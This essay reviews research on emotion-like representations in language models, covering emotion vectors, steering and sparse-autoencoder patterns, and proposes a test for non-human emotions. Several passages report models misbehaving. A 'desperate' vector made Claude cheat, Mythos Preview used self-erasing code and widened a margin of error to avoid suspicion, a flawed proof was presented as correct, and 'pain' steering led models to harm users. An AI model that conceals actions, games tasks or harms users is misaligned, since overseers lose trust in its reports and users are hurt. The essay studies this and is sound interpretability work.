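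Larger models divide emotions more finely. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Llama models complete the phrase "The emotion in this sentence is" after each of 5,000 descriptions of situations. They recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words and worked out which words were special cases of others. For example, with a threshold of 30%, "optimism" would become a branch of "joy" if "joy" made up 40% of the overlap between "optimism" and all the words, but "optimism" made up only 5% of the overlap for "joy".

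The resulting tree was wider and deeper for the model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) than for the one with 8 billion, and wider and deeper still at 405 billion. The much smaller GPT-2 had no meaningful tree. More capable models may therefore have finer emotion concepts, but the trees could only include the 135 emotions on the list.

A model's map of emotions also depends on the material used to extract it. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from vision-language models, using stories, photographs of faces and artificial images. Valence was fairly stable across these sources, but the relations among the emotions changed more between sources than between models. If the source matters this much for six familiar emotions, material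 about situations that only a machine meets might produce a different map altogether.

None of these studies is evidence that AI systems lack states outside human emotion categories. A biologist who tested bats only with sounds that people can hear would learn nothing about their response to ultrasound, and might conclude that bats hear much as we do. Still, language models learned from human writing, which is some reason to expect their states to be mostly human. Any other states would most likely come from later training, in which models work with tools, budgets and automatic graders that few authors have described.

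### Running out of tokens

Some of Claude's vectors become active in situations of this kind. When Claude noted during a long programming session at Anthropic that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. In records from training, "panicked" was active when an interface had stopped working or a username was missing. "Unsettled" and "paranoid" were active when the model kept rechecking its own answers, in one run after it had called an answer absolutely final.

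Sofroniew and colleagues picked these cases because they were interesting. Most of the strong activations in the training records came from intentionally emotional text, such as role play, or from emotional material the model was reading. The wording in the chosen cases is also often agitated, so the vectors may have responded to the words as much as to the situation.

Human equivalents are also easy to find. A student can look up in an exam and see ten minutes left for half the questions, and many people go back to check the stove a third time. By Sznycer and colleagues' rule that the same changes mean the same emotion, a dwindling token budget is a new trigger for an old emotion, just as fear of flying is still fear although early humans never flew. A state with a new trigger would count as a new emotion only if it also produced new changes.

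AI systems may have states outside human emotion categories. When researchers used a "desperate" vector to steer Claude, it could cheat calmly and methodically, whereas desperation often makes people think less clearly. One could argue that the vector's function is to keep Claude pursuing a goal when no legitimate way to reach it remains, and that "desperate" is only the nearest human word. But an accountant facing ruin may also falsify the books with great care, so calm cheating does not show that the vector has a function humans lack.

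More unusually, the model has separate patterns of activity for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. The two patterns for a given emotion are nearly at right angles, so they have almost nothing in common. Yet each set is arranged in much the same way, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. The roles swap with every turn, unlike a person's lasting division between themselves and everyone else. Although this is a strange way to keep track of emotions, both sets cover the same 171 emotions.

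### Emotions or situations

Peiris suggests that human emotion terms may misdescribe what drives the model. On this hypothesis, a model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Emotion vectors capture some of these features because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then work because it partly activates a representation of something like "an agent with few options left".

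One piece of evidence is that steering Mythos Preview towards "perfectionist" made it more careful during programming, just as steering it towards "paranoid" did. Perfectionism is a personality trait, not an emotion. Peiris thinks both put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. This explanation fits the results well, but two different states can also have the same effect, as when fear or politeness makes a person lower their voice.

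In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose during the model's honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted that the trick would work. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain if the vectors are functional emotions. But it seems easy to explain, because an emotion depends on how a creature interprets its situation, and people are often pleased with mistakes they have not noticed.

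Peiris also argues that desperation cannot be the cause of cheating if the cheating model shows no desperation. This assumes that an emotion must show in what the model writes, but human emotions often don't show in what people write. Peiris also says that steering Claude towards desperation changed its tone but not its behaviour, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues reported much more cheating and little change in tone.

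The hypothesis is still plausible, but on the program view such states could be emotions. If a single state for "few options left and nobody watching" changes a model's attention, memory and plans together, a program theorist should call it an emotion whether or not people have a word for it. Peiris says such representations are not emotional in nature. That would be true if they only recorded facts about the situation, but it is much less clear if they reorganized how the model worked.

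Researchers could begin to find out whether AI systems have states outside human emotion categories by comparing two tools that Anthropic already has, a sparse autoencoder and a tool that gives emotion readings. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large stock of recurring patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers don't choose the patterns in advance, but name them afterwards from the texts in which they are active. In one episode, the model Mythos Preview got around a restriction with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a margin of error so that its result would look less suspicious. Patterns named "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active, but the system card gives no emotion readings for either episode.

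Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment patterns were strongly active, the concealment would involve something outside the emotion vectors. But a plan to hide something may be ordinary reasoning, so flat readings alone would not reveal a new emotion. In a related measurement, the system card reports that a pattern for unsafe and risky code had a similarity of about 0.13 to the nearest emotion vectors, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

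### A test for a non-human emotion

A better test would look for a state that arises in response to a recurring type of situation, changes several behaviours together, outlasts its trigger, and is not predicted by human emotion vectors. The search should begin with situations rather than emotion words.

To study a model that is running out of tokens, for example, researchers would write hundreds of coding, translation and research tasks without emotional language, and prepare four versions of each.

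| | Little work left | Much work left |
|---|---|---|
| **Many tokens left** | No problem | No problem |
| **Few tokens left** | No problem | The model may not finish |

A pattern that only tracks the number of tokens left should be active in both versions with few tokens, while one that responds to the problem should be active only in the version that also has a lot of work to do. The versions could differ only in a few numbers, as in the message about Tylenol.

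Next, the researchers would use a sparse autoencoder to find patterns that are active in the problem version across all kinds of task. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) used an autoencoder with 16,384 patterns. If each pattern had a 1% chance of passing the check by accident, about 164 would do so. Repeating the check on new tasks would leave about two of those.

The researchers would then work out how much of each surviving pattern they could reproduce by mixing human emotion vectors. They would need more than the 171 words, which leave out curiosity and homesickness, among others, because a pattern that looked new might only be a human state missing from the list. The comparison should also cover bodily states such as fatigue and traits such as perfectionism. The researchers would subtract everything these emotions, bodily states and traits could account for and keep the remainder.

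Researchers could steer the model with the remainder alone to see what effects it has. Goldenberg and Gross would look for changes in attention, speed and the kind of response, so the researchers could measure what the model recalls from early in the session, how long it deliberates, how often it checks its work, and whether it takes risks or asks for help. They would compare the results with those from steering with random directions of the same size. They would also remove the pattern when the model really was running out of tokens, to see whether all these behaviours returned to normal together.

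To test whether the state lasts, researchers could give the model more tokens and an unrelated task while keeping the visible text identical, as Berg and Kaiser did. Berg and Kaiser also mention Sauers and colleagues, who found that emotion steering left traces they could detect hundreds of tokens after it stopped.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Human vectors account for every pattern | The model applies human concepts to a new situation |
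| A new pattern appears, but steering with it changes nothing | The model represents a fact about its situation |
| It changes one behaviour, such as the length of answers | The model has a specific habit, closer to a reflex |
| It changes several behaviours, but only while active | The model has a brief control state with some features of an emotion |
| It changes several behaviours and outlasts the problem | The model has a functional emotion with no human name |

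The first result would apply only to the situations tested, and an autoencoder could miss a state that is spread thinly over many patterns. The last result would not settle whether the model felt anything. A constructionist might also say the model had learned a new emotion concept.

### Searches that have begun

Berg and Kaiser describe a study in which Han, Chalmers and Izmailov started from rewards and punishments rather than emotion words. They compared a model's activity when it received each in an emotionally neutral task. The comparison yielded a direction in that activity that tracked whether the model was achieving its goal and influenced how readily it backtracked. The direction also aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts. This is the most direct evidence against a separate set of machine emotions, because the researchers found something like human valence without starting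 from human feelings. But comparing reward with punishment is bound to favour a difference between good and bad over any finer state.

Training without any human text can also produce a state that sets priorities. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), an agent had to balance its energy against achievement while training favoured survival. Over 1,000 trials, it put energy first in more than half of the situations it encountered, put achievement first in about 18%, and did something in between in the rest. Its designers had built in a component for setting priorities, and the result resembles hunger more than a new emotion. But it suggests that an agent with more than two needs could develop priorities that do not match any human drive.

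*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* selected 310 of its autoencoder's patterns because they were active on emotional text but not on neutral text. It notes that combinations of these patterns could express states that match none of the eight emotions used to find them. Most combinations could do so, but nobody has yet shown that a model regularly enters one of these unnamed states or behaves in a distinctive way when it does.

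*The Pain Axis* (2026) started with a human concept, pain, and found the state that comes closest to passing the test. It identified a direction for pain in every model tested. The direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering the model observed in the user, and it behaved differently from fear, sadness and negative valence. Larger models steered with this direction chose options that harmed the user far more often than when steered with random directions, although one model answered factual questions as accurately as before. The paper interprets this as a failure to avoid causing harm more than an attempt to escape the state.

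Researchers named one direction in a model "pain" after the texts they used to find it, but the name may not fit what the direction does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered the model with this direction while it completed sentences ending in "I feel:". At the two higher strengths, 9 of 10 and then 10 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless". None of the experiment's 160 completions contained words for physical pain. Many of the guilty words came from multiple-choice lists that the model wrote for itself, so they are weak evidence that it was describing its own state.

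In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. A good word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. They tested the method with words for the length and diversity of a model's answers, which let them control both. The same method might work for a state found in the test above. Researchers could give the state a meaningless name, teach the model to use that name, and check whether the model applied it in new situations where the pattern was active. Calling the state "desperation" from the start would encourage everyone, including the model, to treat it as if it worked like the human emotion.
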